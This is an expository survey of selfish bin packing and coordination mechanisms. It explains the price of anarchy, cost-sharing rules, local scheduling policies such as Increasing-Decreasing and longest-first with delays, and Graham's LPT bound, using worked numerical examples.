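# Packing heuristics as coordination mechanisms for selfish agents

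## Bin packing, selfish items and the price of anarchy

Algorithmic game theory studies computing problems whose inputs belong to self-interested people or programs. Typically, users share a set of resources, such as network links or machines, and each user picks the one that suits them best. A designer who cannot assign users to resources can still set a rule for each resource in advance, specifying the order in which it serves users, whom it admits and how it splits its cost among them. Together, these rules are called a coordination mechanism. Simple packing algorithms can supply the rules, and bin packing, the problem these algorithms come from, is also a simple setting for measuring how much efficiency is lost when users choose selfishly.

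In bin packing, a list of items, each with a size above 0 and at most 1, must be put into as few bins of capacity 1 as possible, without splitting any item. Applications include storing files on disks and packing data packets into time slots (Kleiman, 2011, *Packing, Scheduling and Covering Problems in a Game-Theoretic Perspective*). For example, six items of sizes 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 2, so they need at least two bins, and two are enough if each holds one 0.4 and two 0.3s.

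### Why the minimum is hard to find

With six items one can try every packing, but long lists have too many packings to try. Nobody knows a method that always finds the minimum number of bins in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Such a method would also solve PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether given whole numbers that add up to 2B can be divided into two groups that each add up to B. If we divide each number by B and treat the results as item sizes, the sizes total 2, and the items fit into two bins exactly when the partition exists. (The six items above come from the numbers 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 with B = 10.) PARTITION is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Hao and Michini (2025) note in *Integer-splittable Bin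 Packing Games* that bin packing is strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays hard even when the sizes are fractions built from fairly small whole numbers.

The same argument gives a lower bound on the approximation ratio. An algorithm that always used fewer than 3/2 times the minimum number of bins would find a two-bin packing whenever one exists, and so would solve PARTITION. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm therefore uses three or more bins on some list that fits into two.

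In practice people use packing heuristics, which are fast algorithms that don't guarantee the minimum number of bins. First Fit takes the items in order of arrival and puts each into the earliest-opened bin that has room, opening a new bin only when none does. Best Fit puts each item into the fullest bin that has room. Best Fit Decreasing, or BFD, sorts the items from largest to smallest and then runs Best Fit. On the six items, BFD puts the two 0.4s together for a load of 0.8, which leaves no room for a 0.3. Three of the 0.3s then go into a second bin, for a load of 0.9, and the last one needs a third bin. First Fit gives the same packing if the items arrive from largest to smallest, but finds the optimum if they arrive as 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3.

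The usual yardstick for a heuristic is its asymptotic approximation ratio. Write A(L) for the number of bins that algorithm A uses on a list L, and OPT(L) for the minimum. The ratio is the smallest number R for which some constant K gives

A(L) ≤ R · OPT(L) + K for every list L.

R is 11/9, or about 1.22, for BFD (recounted in Wang and Zhang, 2022, *Best Cost-Sharing Rule Design for Selfish Bin Packing*) and 1.7 for First Fit.

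On the six items, BFD used three bins where the optimum is two. This ratio of 3/2 is well above 11/9, but the constant K absorbs the excess. The ratio is high largely because the instance is so small. With three copies of the list, the optimum is six bins and BFD uses seven, three holding two 0.4s each and four holding three 0.3s each. Kleiman works asymptotically because this makes the analysis robust to such oddities in small instances. Larger instances do not improve the worst-case ratio of every heuristic, though. *Optimal analysis of Best Fit bin packing* gives, for every value of the optimum, a list on which First Fit and Best Fit both use exactly 1.7 times the optimum, rounded down.

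A planner with more computing time can do far better than BFD on long lists. Wang and Zhang credit Fernandez de la Vega and Lueker with a family of polynomial-time algorithms whose asymptotic ratios get arbitrarily close to 1, and Hoberg and Rothvoss with an algorithm that uses at most O(log OPT) more bins than the optimum. They add that no one has yet ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm that never needs more than one extra bin, even assuming P ≠ NP.

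### When each item picks its own bin

All of this assumes that the algorithm decides where each item goes. Bilò's *On the Packing of Selfish Items* (2006) dropped that assumption. In this game, known as selfish bin packing, every item belongs to an agent who chooses its bin. Each bin in use costs 1, and its items split that cost in proportion to their sizes, so an item of size a in a bin whose contents have total size H pays a/H. Choosing a bin without enough room carries an infinite cost. The agents' total payment therefore equals the number of bins in use, which is the social cost to be minimized.

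Bilò had communication networks in mind. Two points are joined by many parallel links with the same bandwidth and fixed price. The users of a link split its price according to how much of its bandwidth they use, so each user wants the busiest link that still has room.

In Miyazawa and Vignatti's *Lower Bounds on the Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, an item of size a moves from a bin with load H to one with load H′ if it fits there and a/(H′ + a) < a/H. Cancelling the numerator a gives H′ + a > H, so an agent only compares the new bin's load after the move with the old bin's load before it.

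A packing is a Nash equilibrium, or stable, when no item can lower its payment by changing bins while the others stay where they are. If cᵢ(b) is what item i pays in packing b, then b is stable when cᵢ(b) ≤ cᵢ(b′) for every item i and every packing b′ that differs from b only in which bin holds i. These equilibria are pure, meaning that each agent chooses one bin rather than randomizing.

BFD's three-bin packing of the six items passes this test. Each row of the table shows the result of moving one kind of item to each of the other two bins.

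| Item | Pays now | In {0.4, 0.4} | In {0.3, 0.3, 0.3} | In {0.3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, paired | 0.4/0.8 = 0.50 | stays | no room (1.3) | 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 0.3, one of three | 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 | no room (1.1) | stays | 0.3/0.6 = 0.50 |
| 0.3, alone | 0.3/0.3 = 1.00 | no room (1.1) | no room (1.2) | stays |

No item gains by moving to an empty bin, because an item alone in a bin always pays 1. So the packing is stable, although it uses one more bin than necessary and one agent pays the full cost of a bin that is 70 per cent empty. The optimal packing is also stable, because both of its bins are full and no item can move into the other.

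BFD does not always produce a stable packing under this cost rule. For items of sizes 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, it packs 0.6 with 0.3, which leaves too little room for 0.15, so 0.15 goes with 0.5. The item of size 0.3 is then in a bin with load 0.9, but moving to the other bin would bring that bin's load to 0.95, so it moves.

A Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable moves by single items. In a strong equilibrium, no group of items can move together so that every member of the group pays less. The three-bin packing is not a strong equilibrium, because two items can both pay less by moving together. If one 0.4 and one of the three grouped 0.3s join the lone 0.3, that bin is exactly full. The 0.4 then pays 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the 0.3 that moved pays 0.30 instead of 0.33. Neither would gain by moving alone. The 0.4 left behind can then join the two remaining 0.3s, which makes the packing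 optimal.

### How bad a stable packing can be

A game can have many equilibria of different quality, so two measures are in use, one for the worst and one for the best. Let G be a game (here, a list of items), OPT(G) the fewest bins that can hold it, and n(b) the number of bins in a packing b. Then

PoA(G) = max n(b)/OPT(G) over all Nash equilibria b of G,

PoS(G) = min n(b)/OPT(G) over all Nash equilibria b of G.

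These are the price of anarchy and the price of stability of one game. For bin packing as a whole, one takes the worst game for each value of the optimum and lets the optimum grow:

PoA = lim sup, as k → ∞, of sup { PoA(G) : OPT(G) = k },

and likewise for PoS. The reason for going to the limit is the one that applied to heuristics. In three copies of the six-item list, the three lone 0.3s would gather in one bin, and the stable packing would have seven bins against six.

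For the six items, the price of anarchy is 3/2. No stable packing uses four bins, because any two bins in a stable packing together hold more than 1. If they held 1 or less, an item in the emptier bin would fit into the fuller one and pay less there. Four bins would therefore hold more than 2, but the items total exactly 2. The price of stability is 1, since the optimum is stable.

That second fact holds for every list. Suppose items move, starting from an optimal packing, as long as any of them gains. Each move makes the destination bin fuller than either of the two bins involved was before. The sequence of loads, sorted from largest to smallest, therefore rises in dictionary order with every move, so no packing repeats and the process must stop at an equilibrium. No item gains by opening an empty bin, so the number of bins never increases and the equilibrium is still optimal. Bilò concluded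 that every such game has a stable packing and that the price of stability is 1.

The price of anarchy was harder to bound. A crude bound is fewer than 2·OPT + 1 bins, because in a stable packing at most one bin is half full or emptier, and the items' total size is at most OPT. Bilò lowered the factor from 2 to 5/3 by ordering the bins from fullest to emptiest and treating those after the first OPT as surplus. If the first OPT bins are at least 3/4 full on average, at most OPT/4 of volume remains for the surplus bins. All but one of these are more than half full, so there are at most about OPT/2 of them. If the surplus bins, leaving out the emptiest, are at least 5/8 full on average, then so are the first OPT bins, and the same arithmetic gives at most 3/5 of OPT surplus bins.

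The hard case is when both averages are low. Consider the bins among the first OPT that are less than 3/4 full. With at most one exception, they contain no item of size up to 1/4, since it would move to a fuller bin of the same kind. Nor do they contain an item between 1/4 and 3/8, since it would gain by moving to a surplus bin with that much room. So each contains a single item larger than 1/2. A similar argument covers the surplus bins. Two items larger than 1/2 cannot share a bin in any packing, so the optimum must be large too. If g is the number of surplus bins, counting volume gives a total of at most 2·OPT − (g − 1)/2 bins, while the total is OPT + g by definition. The two expressions are equal when g is about two thirds of OPT, which gives the upper bound of 5/3. For the lower bound, Bilò gave a list with a stable packing of eight bins and an optimum of five, and the list can be repeated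 any number of times. These bounds left the price of anarchy between 1.6 and 1.667.

Epstein and Kleiman then narrowed the range to between 1.6416 and 1.6428. Their lower bound, which Kleiman sets out in full, is the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/64 + 1/1024 + … ≈ 1.64163,

where the j-th term is 2 to the power −j(j − 1)/2. Each term counts bins of one kind. Suppose the optimum is n bins, for some large n. The list has n items just over 1/2, about 3n/2 items of about 1/4, about 7n/8 items of about 1/8, and so on, and these fill the n bins almost perfectly when the sizes are mixed. In the stable packing each size keeps to itself. The half-size items sit alone in n bins, the quarters sit in threes in n/2 bins, and the eighths in sevens in n/8 bins. A quarter-size item is then in a bin about 3/4 full, and if it joined a half-size item it would again be in a bin about 3/4 full. Every tempting move is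 a near-tie of this sort, and Kleiman adjusts the sizes by tiny amounts so that each tie falls against moving.

The exact price of anarchy is still unknown, because the upper bound of 1.6428 is slightly higher than the lower bound. Dósa and Epstein (2019) raised the lower bound in *A new lower bound on the price of anarchy of selfish bin packing*, leaving a gap of less than 0.0012. The gap is too small to matter in practice, since both bounds mean that selfish items can use about 64 per cent more bins than they need. Other formulas for dividing a bin's cost give a lower price of anarchy, and a separate section covers them.

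Letting the agents coordinate their moves eliminates the loss in the six-item example but barely reduces it in the worst case. Epstein and Kleiman showed that the strong equilibria, in which no group of agents can all gain by moving together, are exactly the packings produced by the Subset Sum algorithm, which greedily fills each new bin as full as the remaining items allow. *Parametric Packing of Selfish Items and the Subset Sum Algorithm* (Epstein, Kleiman and Mestre, 2009) proved that the algorithm's asymptotic ratio is 1 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/15 + …, or about 1.6067, so the price of anarchy over strong equilibria is the same. Coordination therefore lowers the worst-case ratio only from about 1.64 to 1.61, which means that most of the loss comes from the agents' objectives rather than their failure to coordinate.

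The loss also depends on items being indivisible. Hao and Michini study a version in which an agent may split an item into whole units and spread them over several bins. When all bins have the same capacity and cost, every equilibrium uses the fewest possible bins, but an equilibrium may not exist. For example, with five items of size 5 and bins of capacity 8, some agent always has a better move.

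### Time, information and cooperation

Bilò places the price of anarchy third in a series of what Christos Papadimitriou called compromises, each forced by a scarce resource. The approximation ratio measures the loss from limited computing time. The competitive ratio measures the loss from limited information in online algorithms, which must place each item before seeing the next. The price of anarchy measures the loss from a lack of cooperation. All three compare an outcome with what could be achieved by a planner who knows every item, can compute for as long as necessary and can decide where each item goes.

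The six items are enough to produce each kind of loss. BFD has the whole list and full control over where items go, but it ends with three bins because it does not search through the alternatives. An online algorithm can lose a factor of at least 3/2 however long it computes. Suppose only the two 0.4s have arrived. If the algorithm puts them together and four 0.3s follow, it will need three bins where two would have been enough. If it keeps them apart and nothing follows, it has used two bins where one would have been enough. In the selfish game, the three-bin packing persists even if every agent knows all the sizes and has unlimited computing time, because the 0.3 alone in its bin fits in no other bin and no other agent gains by moving alone.

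On long lists, limited computing time adds almost nothing to the number of bins used, because efficient algorithms have ratios arbitrarily close to 1. Limited information adds considerably more, since no online algorithm has an asymptotic ratio below 1.54. Lack of cooperation leads to a ratio of about 1.64 if the agents settle on the worst stable packing, but adds no bins if they settle on the best.

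Suppose an authority can impose a starting packing but cannot stop agents from leaving it. Bilò observed that no profitable move opens a new bin, so a starting packing within a factor c of the optimum leads to a stable packing within the same factor. If the authority starts from BFD's packing, the stable packing that results uses at most 11/9 of the optimal number of bins, plus a constant.

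## What makes an allocation rule a coordination mechanism

*Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, 2004) considers a designer who has to announce each resource's rule before any users arrive and cannot intervene afterwards. This designer knows much less than an authority that has to know every item before imposing a starting packing.

### The definition

The setting, which they call a coordination model, has four parts:

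- a set N of n players;
- a set M of facilities, such as machines, links or bins;
- for each player i, a collection Σᵢ of strategies, each of which is a set of facilities to use;
- for each facility j, a set Cʲ of permitted cost functions. A cost function takes the loads of all n players, counting 0 for those who stay away, and returns what each player pays. Players who stay away pay nothing.

A coordination mechanism is a choice of one cost function from Cʲ for every facility j. An ordinary congestion game has only one cost function per facility, so the designer has nothing to choose.

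The main example is scheduling on identical machines. Each job picks one machine and wants to finish early, and the social cost is the makespan, the time when the last job finishes. A cost function is permitted if, for every set of jobs on the machine, the last job finishes no earlier than their total length. With jobs of lengths 2 and 4, a machine could release the first at time 4 and the second at time 8. The model permits this even though it is wasteful, since both jobs could be done by time 6.

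Once the designer has chosen a mechanism c, every list of loads w produces a game. The price of anarchy of the mechanism is

PA(c) = sup over w, and over all equilibria E of the game for w, of sc(w; c; E)/opt(w).

Here sc is the social cost, and opt(w) is the lowest social cost achievable with any permitted mechanism and any choice of strategies. *Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (Cole, Correa and colleagues, 2010) points out that this bound applies to the mechanism rather than to a single game, because it covers every game the mechanism can induce.

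Selfish bin packing has the same form. The items are the players, the bins are the facilities, and the permitted cost functions are the ways of dividing a bin's cost among items that fit. The social cost is the sum of the payments instead of the maximum. Bilò's proportional sharing is one of many possible rules for dividing the cost, and the price of anarchy of about 1.64 is the value for that rule.

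### What the designer may not do

For two machines and six jobs of lengths 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the optimal makespan is 10, with one 4 and two 3s on each machine. If each machine's rule could depend on all six jobs, including those on the other machine, both machines could compute the same optimal split. Each could then run its own three jobs without delay and hold any other job until time 1000. Whatever the other jobs did, a job would finish by time 10 on its assigned machine and after time 1000 on the other machine. The jobs would still choose, but each would have only one sensible choice, so the rule would in effect assign them directly.

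Christodoulou and colleagues require rules to be local, meaning that what happens at a machine depends only on the jobs there. The rule may use the identities of those jobs and also the total number of jobs in the system. A local rule may lack the information needed to determine which jobs should share a machine. With two machines, for example, two jobs of length 4 should be together if the only other job has length 8, but apart if the other jobs are four of length 3. Cole and colleagues distinguish local rules, which may use the time a job would take on other machines, from strongly local rules, which may use only its time on the machine it is on.

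Locality is not enough if the designer knows the jobs in advance, because the designer could write the two lists of three jobs into the rules, and each machine could enforce its own list by looking only at the jobs that turn up. The designer must therefore commit to the rules before the loads are known. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the designer has a prediction of demand that may be wrong.

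In *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012) calculated how much these two restrictions together raise the price of anarchy in a routing problem. Many tiny users divide between two parallel links, each with a travel time of the form ax + b, where x is the traffic on that link. Without intervention, the price of anarchy is 4/3. A designer who knew the total traffic, or whose rules could depend on the traffic on both links, could reduce it to 1. With local rules fixed in advance, the best achievable ratio is between 1.191 and 1.192, provided that travel times never fall as traffic rises.

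The designer may also delay or reorder users but never speed them up. Otherwise the best mechanism would set every finishing time to zero. Delays are usually easy to impose. A machine can hold a finished job, and a road authority can lower the speed limit or restrict entry. Reordering stays within this limit because the job that runs k-th finishes no earlier than the total length of the first k jobs. *Optimizing the Social Cost of Congestion Games by Imposing Variable Delays* (2014) relaxes the condition, letting travel time fall for some units of traffic as long as it does not fall on average.

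Adding delay to a link can reduce total travel time. In the Pigou network, one link takes time x when it carries x units of traffic, and the other always takes time 1. One unit of traffic all uses the first link, since it is never slower than the second, and the total travel time is 1. An even split would reduce the total to 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4. Suppose the designer makes the first link infinitely slow whenever it carries more than 1/2. Half the traffic then moves to the second link, the total falls to 3/4, and no traffic incurs the added delay. The same threshold minimizes total travel time for any amount of traffic.

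Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga proved that the sudden jump is essential on parallel links, where continuous increases never help. With continuous travel times, all links in use are equally slow at equilibrium. If the increases shift any traffic, some link carries more than before, so it is at least as slow as before. Every other link in use is now just as slow as that one.

Finally, the ratio compares equilibria with the original optimum. Suppose a rule holds every job until time 1000 on every machine. All assignments are then equally good, so every equilibrium is optimal under the rule, and a ratio based on that optimum would be 1. The original optimum for the six jobs is 10, so the ratio is 100.

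### Why the target is a ratio

To achieve a good approximation ratio or competitive ratio, one designs an approximation algorithm or an online algorithm. Christodoulou and colleagues observed that the price of anarchy had no such counterpart to design, and proposed coordination mechanisms to fill the gap. The closest parallel is with online algorithms. A coordination model corresponds to an online problem, a mechanism to an online algorithm, and the price of anarchy to the competitive ratio. In both cases, the designer commits to a rule, an adversary picks the worst input for it, and the ratio is the resulting cost divided by the optimal cost for that input.

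The parallel also explains why the designer minimizes a worst-case ratio instead of the cost on each input. In general, no single rule is best on every input. The table compares two mechanisms for two machines. Under one, both machines run longer jobs first. Under the other, which Christodoulou and colleagues call Increasing-Decreasing, one machine runs shorter jobs first and the other longer jobs first.

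| Job lengths | Optimal makespan | Longer first on both | Increasing-Decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 20, 10, 9 | 30 | 30 | 39 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

On the first list, under Increasing-Decreasing, the 21 goes to the machine that runs longer jobs first. The 20 would finish there at time 41, so it chooses the other machine, where it waits behind the 9 and the 10 and finishes at 39. On the second list, Increasing-Decreasing puts the two 3s on the same machine, which is optimal, while running longer jobs first on both machines separates them. Neither rule is better on every list, but running longer jobs first on both machines has the better worst-case ratio, 7/6 against at least 4/3 for Increasing-Decreasing.

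### Tolls, payments and partial control

Tolls also change what users pay, and Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga note that one can read an added delay as a toll that depends on traffic. The main difference is that research on tolls usually leaves the toll out of the social cost, while the social cost of a coordination mechanism must include whatever the mechanism adds. In Pigou's network, a toll of x on the first link makes its total price 2x, so one unit of traffic splits evenly, which is optimal. The social cost is then 3/4 if the toll is left out. If the x were extra delay, each user's total delay would be 1, and the outcome would be as bad as with no intervention.

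Tolls also tend to require more information, since the designer typically sets them with full knowledge of demand. Christodoulou and colleagues describe the usual toll as a constant charge, which they consider very limited when total traffic is unknown. In Pigou's network, a constant toll of 1/2 on the first link still works for any amount of traffic. But if the two links instead take times x² and x, the right toll on the first is 0.5 for 2.5 units of traffic and 2 for 8 units.

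In mechanism design with payments, agents hold private information, such as the true length of a job, and the designer pays them so that it is in their interest to report it honestly. The original coordination mechanisms use no payments or reports, because each machine's rule works with the actual loads of the jobs that arrive. Some later work combines the two ideas by looking for scheduling rules that also make it worthwhile for agents to be honest.

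A designer with more power can use a Stackelberg strategy, placing some agents directly so that the remaining selfish agents choose in ways that produce a good overall outcome. If the designer places every agent, the game becomes an ordinary optimization problem. Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006) object in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling* that many known methods for tolls and Stackelberg strategies need global knowledge of the system, and therefore a lot of communication. Local rules avoid this but give the weaker guarantees described above.

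### Where an algorithm can enter

When a resource serves its users one at a time, an algorithm can set the priority order. Immorlica and colleagues had every machine run its shortest jobs first, and proved that the equilibria are exactly the schedules that a shortest-first greedy algorithm can produce. Any guarantee for the greedy algorithm therefore also holds for selfish jobs. *Coordination Mechanisms with Time-Dependent Processing Times* (2026) studies jobs that take longer the later they start, and proves a tight bound of 2 on the price of anarchy of a rule that gives priority to the jobs whose length grows most slowly.

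A packing algorithm can also serve as an admission test. *Prices of anarchy of selfish 2D bin packing games* (Fernandes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the items are rectangles and the bins are unit squares. Deciding whether a set of items fits into one bin is NP-complete even for squares, so the game uses a fast packing algorithm as the test. If the algorithm fails to pack the contents of a bin, every item there has an infinite cost. The test is local, and the designer can announce it in advance. It may reject a set that would fit, but it never accepts one that doesn't, because it has to produce the packing. The paper mostly treats the algorithm as a parameter of the game, but its concluding remarks add that one may also see it as a coordination mechanism, especially if its price of anarchy has an acceptable upper bound.

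The third place an algorithm can be used is in dividing a bin's cost among its items. In a bin with items of sizes 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, proportional shares charge the largest item 0.40, while equal shares charge each item 0.33. Both rules are easy to compute, but they create different incentives, because items prefer fuller bins under proportional shares and bins with more items under equal shares.

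Using an algorithm to compute an equilibrium and propose it to the agents differs from using it as a coordination mechanism, because it leaves the rules of the game unchanged. Immorlica and colleagues cite an algorithm by Gairing and co-authors for jobs that can each run on only some of the machines. It finds an equilibrium in polynomial time with a makespan of at most twice the optimum. The algorithm needs the full list of jobs, so it can run only after the agents are known, and its guarantee covers only the equilibrium it finds. If all the jobs on a machine finish together, the worst equilibria for such jobs have makespans that exceed the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of machines. A bound on a mechanism's price of anarchy, by contrast, covers every equilibrium the agents might reach.

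### The optimum under the mechanism

Some authors compare equilibria with the best outcome under the mechanism itself. In *Price of Anarchy for Congestion and Scheduling Games via Vector Fitting*, Kashaev (2025) uses "coordination ratio" for the comparison between the worst equilibrium and the original optimum, and "price of anarchy of the game" for the comparison between the worst equilibrium and the best assignment under the chosen rule. The 2004 definition corresponds to Kashaev's coordination ratio, although Christodoulou and colleagues used both names for it.

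Kashaev's main application is to weighted jobs, where the social cost is the weighted sum of finishing times. For a fixed assignment of jobs to machines, Smith's Rule minimizes this cost by running the jobs on each machine in increasing order of length divided by weight. A rule called Rand draws a random order instead. If two jobs have ratios r and s, the one with ratio r goes first with probability s/(r + s).

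The price of anarchy and the coordination ratio can differ even on a single machine. Suppose two jobs each have weight 1, and their lengths are 1 and 3. Running the short job first gives finishing times of 1 and 4, for a total of 5, while the reverse order gives 3 and 4, for a total of 7. Rand runs the short job first with probability 3/4, so its expected total is 5.5. The jobs have no choice of machine, so the price of anarchy is 1. The coordination ratio is 5.5/5 = 1.1, because it includes the loss from sometimes running the long job first.

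The next table gives the bounds for many machines, where a job's length may depend on the machine. Proportional Sharing runs all of a machine's jobs in parallel, at speeds proportional to their weights.

| Rule | Against the original optimum | Against the optimum under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smith's Rule | 4 | 4 |
| Proportional Sharing | 2.618 | 2.618 |
| Rand | at most 2.133 | at most 2 |

The two columns are the same for Smith's Rule because it already orders each machine's jobs optimally. Proportional Sharing's worst case is equally bad under either measure. Only Rand's bound improves with the easier comparison.

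Only the first column is suitable for comparing rules, because each rule has its own denominator in the second. That column shows that a worse order can be worth accepting. Under Smith's Rule, a high-priority job delays others without any penalty to itself. Cole and colleagues showed that Proportional Sharing and Rand give each job a penalty equal to the delay it causes, which leads jobs to choose machines better.

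For bin packing, the choice of benchmark does not matter when the designer changes only how to divide a bin's cost. The shares still add up to 1, so the best packing uses the same number of bins under every formula. The choice can matter when the designer adds an admission test, because rejecting sets of items that fit in a bin may raise the number of bins the best packing needs. The upper bounds of Fernandes and colleagues hold against the original optimum, since their proofs compare the number of bins with the total area of the items and the number of squares too large to share a bin.

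## Priority orders that lead selfish jobs to a greedy schedule

The study of the price of anarchy began with scheduling on identical machines. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009) proposed the measure in *Worst-case Equilibria*, first presented in 1999, and applied it to agents who share a network of parallel links. These links can also represent identical machines. Christodoulou and colleagues then asked how much a designer could lower the price of anarchy by choosing the machines' rules.

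In their scheduling game, n jobs choose among m identical machines, and the social cost is the makespan.

### Collisions under a random order

Suppose each machine runs its jobs in random order. Each of the other jobs on a machine runs before a given job half the time, so a job of length w that shares a machine with other jobs of total length L has an expected finish time of w + L/2.

With m jobs of length 1, the optimal schedule puts one job on each machine and has makespan 1. Jobs may also use mixed strategies, picking their machines at random. If every job picks each machine with probability 1/m, a job expects to meet (m − 1)/m other jobs on any machine it picks. No job can gain by changing its probabilities, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

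When m unit jobs each choose one of m machines uniformly at random, the expected makespan is the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when m balls fall at random into m bins. With two machines, the jobs land on the same machine half the time, so the expected makespan is 3/2, which is also the exact price of anarchy for two machines. With three machines, the expected makespan is 17/9, or about 1.89. For large m, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to log m / log log m.

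Using the same fixed order on every machine does not prevent these collisions. Suppose two machines both run job *a* before job *b*, and *a* finishes at time 1 on either machine. If *a* chooses its machine by tossing a coin, *b* expects to finish at time 3/2 on either machine, so *b* may as well toss a coin too. To avoid collisions, the designer has to give each job a reason to prefer one machine.

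### Opposite orders on two machines

The Increasing-Decreasing rule leads selfish jobs to a greedy schedule by running shorter jobs first on one machine and longer jobs first on the other. The longest job then always goes to the decreasing machine and the shortest to the increasing machine, because each runs first there.

With three jobs, the schedule is also optimal. The middle job would wait for the shortest job on the increasing machine and for the longest job on the decreasing machine, so it joins the shortest and leaves the longest alone.

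The rule can fail with only four jobs, of lengths 2 + ε, 2, 1 and 1 − ε for some small ε > 0. The job of length 2 + ε goes on the decreasing machine, and the two short jobs go on the increasing one, where they finish at 1 − ε and 2 − ε. The job of length 2 joins the short jobs because it would finish at 4 − ε there and at 4 + ε on the decreasing machine. The makespan is therefore 4 − ε, while the optimum is 3, with 2 + ε and 1 − ε on one machine and 2 and 1 on the other. The ratio approaches 4/3 as ε approaches 0.

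*Coordination mechanisms with hybrid local policies* (Lee, Leung and Pinedo, 2011) extends the idea to any number of machines, some running shorter jobs first and others longer jobs first. It gives the exact price of anarchy for the makespan.

### Longest first, with tiny delays

Christodoulou and colleagues obtained a better guarantee by using the same order on every machine and adding delays to tell the machines apart. Their mechanism has two parts:

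- Every machine runs its jobs from longest to shortest, and runs jobs of equal length in a fixed order of their names.
- Machine j releases each job at a time whose last digit is j. If the job finishes at time t, the release time lies between t and (1 + δ)t, where δ is a small number that the designer fixes in advance.

The digits are in base m + 1, which has exactly one non-zero digit for each machine. Many release times qualify, so the machine uses one with as few digits as possible. With nine machines, the base is ten. If δ = 0.01 and a job finishes at 1.362, machine 8 releases it at 1.368 and machine 7 at 1.37. Different machines' release times end in different digits, so a job never has two equally good machines. Releasing a job late doesn't delay the machine's next job, so the delays do not accumulate.

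These two properties leave only one equilibrium. The longest job runs first on any machine, so the other jobs cannot affect its release time, and exactly one machine is best for it. It chooses that machine in every equilibrium and has no reason to randomize. The second-longest job can be delayed only by the longest, whose choice is already fixed, so it also has exactly one best machine. The same reasoning applies to each remaining job, in order of decreasing length.

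In this equilibrium, each job in turn has joined the machine where it would finish earliest. This is the schedule of the greedy algorithm LPT ("longest processing time first"). The delays can change the algorithm's choice only when two finishing times are within a factor of 1 + δ of each other.

This example has two machines and jobs of lengths 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, with δ = 0.01. The base is 3, so release times on machine 1 end in 1 and those on machine 2 end in 2. The table gives the release times in decimal.

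| Job, in priority order | Release on machine 1 | Release on machine 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 3 | 3.012 | 3.025 | machine 1 |
| second 3 | 6.037 | 3.025 | machine 2 |
| first 2 | 5.037 | 5.000 | machine 2 |
| second 2 | 5.037 | 7.025 | machine 1 |
| third 2 | 7.000 | 7.025 | machine 1 |

Some jobs leave without delay. For instance, 5 is written as 12 in base 3, so it already has the right ending for machine 2. The makespan is 7, while Increasing-Decreasing achieves the optimum of 6 on this list.

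### Graham's bound

On m machines, the LPT makespan is at most 4/3 − 1/(3m) times the optimal makespan. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) dates this result to a 1969 paper by Graham, three years after his analysis of list scheduling, the same greedy algorithm with the jobs in any order. The following proof also allows for the delays.

Let p be the length of the job that leaves last, and let OPT be the optimal makespan. We can delete all jobs that come after this one in the priority order. They run behind it, so deleting them doesn't change its release time, and it cannot raise OPT. Every remaining job has length at least p.

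Suppose first that p is at most OPT/3. All the jobs together have total length at most m · OPT, so the others have at most m · OPT − p. When the last job chooses, some machine therefore has a load of at most OPT − p/m. The job could finish there by

OPT − p/m + p = OPT + (1 − 1/m) · p ≤ (4/3 − 1/(3m)) · OPT.

Now suppose that p is greater than OPT/3. No machine in an optimal schedule can run three of the remaining jobs, so at most 2m jobs remain. In the equilibrium, the m longest go to separate machines, since each finishes sooner on an empty machine than behind a job at least as long. If the last job is one of these, it finishes at time p, which is at most OPT.

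Otherwise, it is number m + k in the order, for some k from 1 to m. An optimal schedule puts these m + k jobs on m machines with at most two on each, so at most m − k jobs are alone. At least one of the m − k + 1 longest jobs therefore has a partner of length at least p. So job number m − k + 1 and the last job have total length at most OPT.

In the equilibrium, jobs m − k + 1 to m chose k different machines. Only k − 1 jobs have chosen since then, so at least one of these machines still has a single job. The last job could join it and finish by OPT.

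In both cases, the delays raise the release time by a factor of at most 1 + δ. The price of anarchy is therefore at most (1 + δ)(4/3 − 1/(3m)), and the designer can make δ as small as desired.

Graham also showed that the bound is tight. One example on m machines has three jobs of length m and two jobs of each length from m + 1 to 2m − 1. The optimum is 3m, but LPT fills every machine to 3m − 1 before placing the last job of length m, so its makespan is 4m − 1. The five jobs in the table are the case m = 2. For m = 3, the lengths are 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3, and LPT's makespan is 11, while the optimum is 9.

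### From approximation ratio to price of anarchy

Longest-first thus inherits the approximation ratio of its greedy algorithm, as shortest-first does. The same holds for other priority orders, under these conditions:

- All machines use the same order, and the order of two jobs does not depend on which other jobs are present.
- Each job cares only about its own finishing time, which depends only on the jobs ahead of it.
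- The machines know the true lengths of their jobs.
- Either no job ever has two equally good machines, or one considers only pure equilibria.

The algorithm's own ratio may need further assumptions. Graham's bound, for example, assumes that a job's length does not depend on when it starts.

Showing that the algorithm's schedule is an equilibrium would not be enough, because other equilibria might be worse. *Fair Coordination in Strategic Scheduling* (Lee, Abate and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting where each job tries to minimize the total load of its machine. LPT still finds a pure equilibrium, in a number of steps proportional to n log n. But for jobs of lengths 2, 2, 1 and 1 on two machines, putting the two 2s together is also stable, because a 2 that moved would still be on a machine with load 4. This schedule has a makespan of 4, while LPT achieves the optimum of 3. Under longest-first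 priority, one of the 2s would finish at time 4, so it would switch machines, run before the 1s and finish at time 2.

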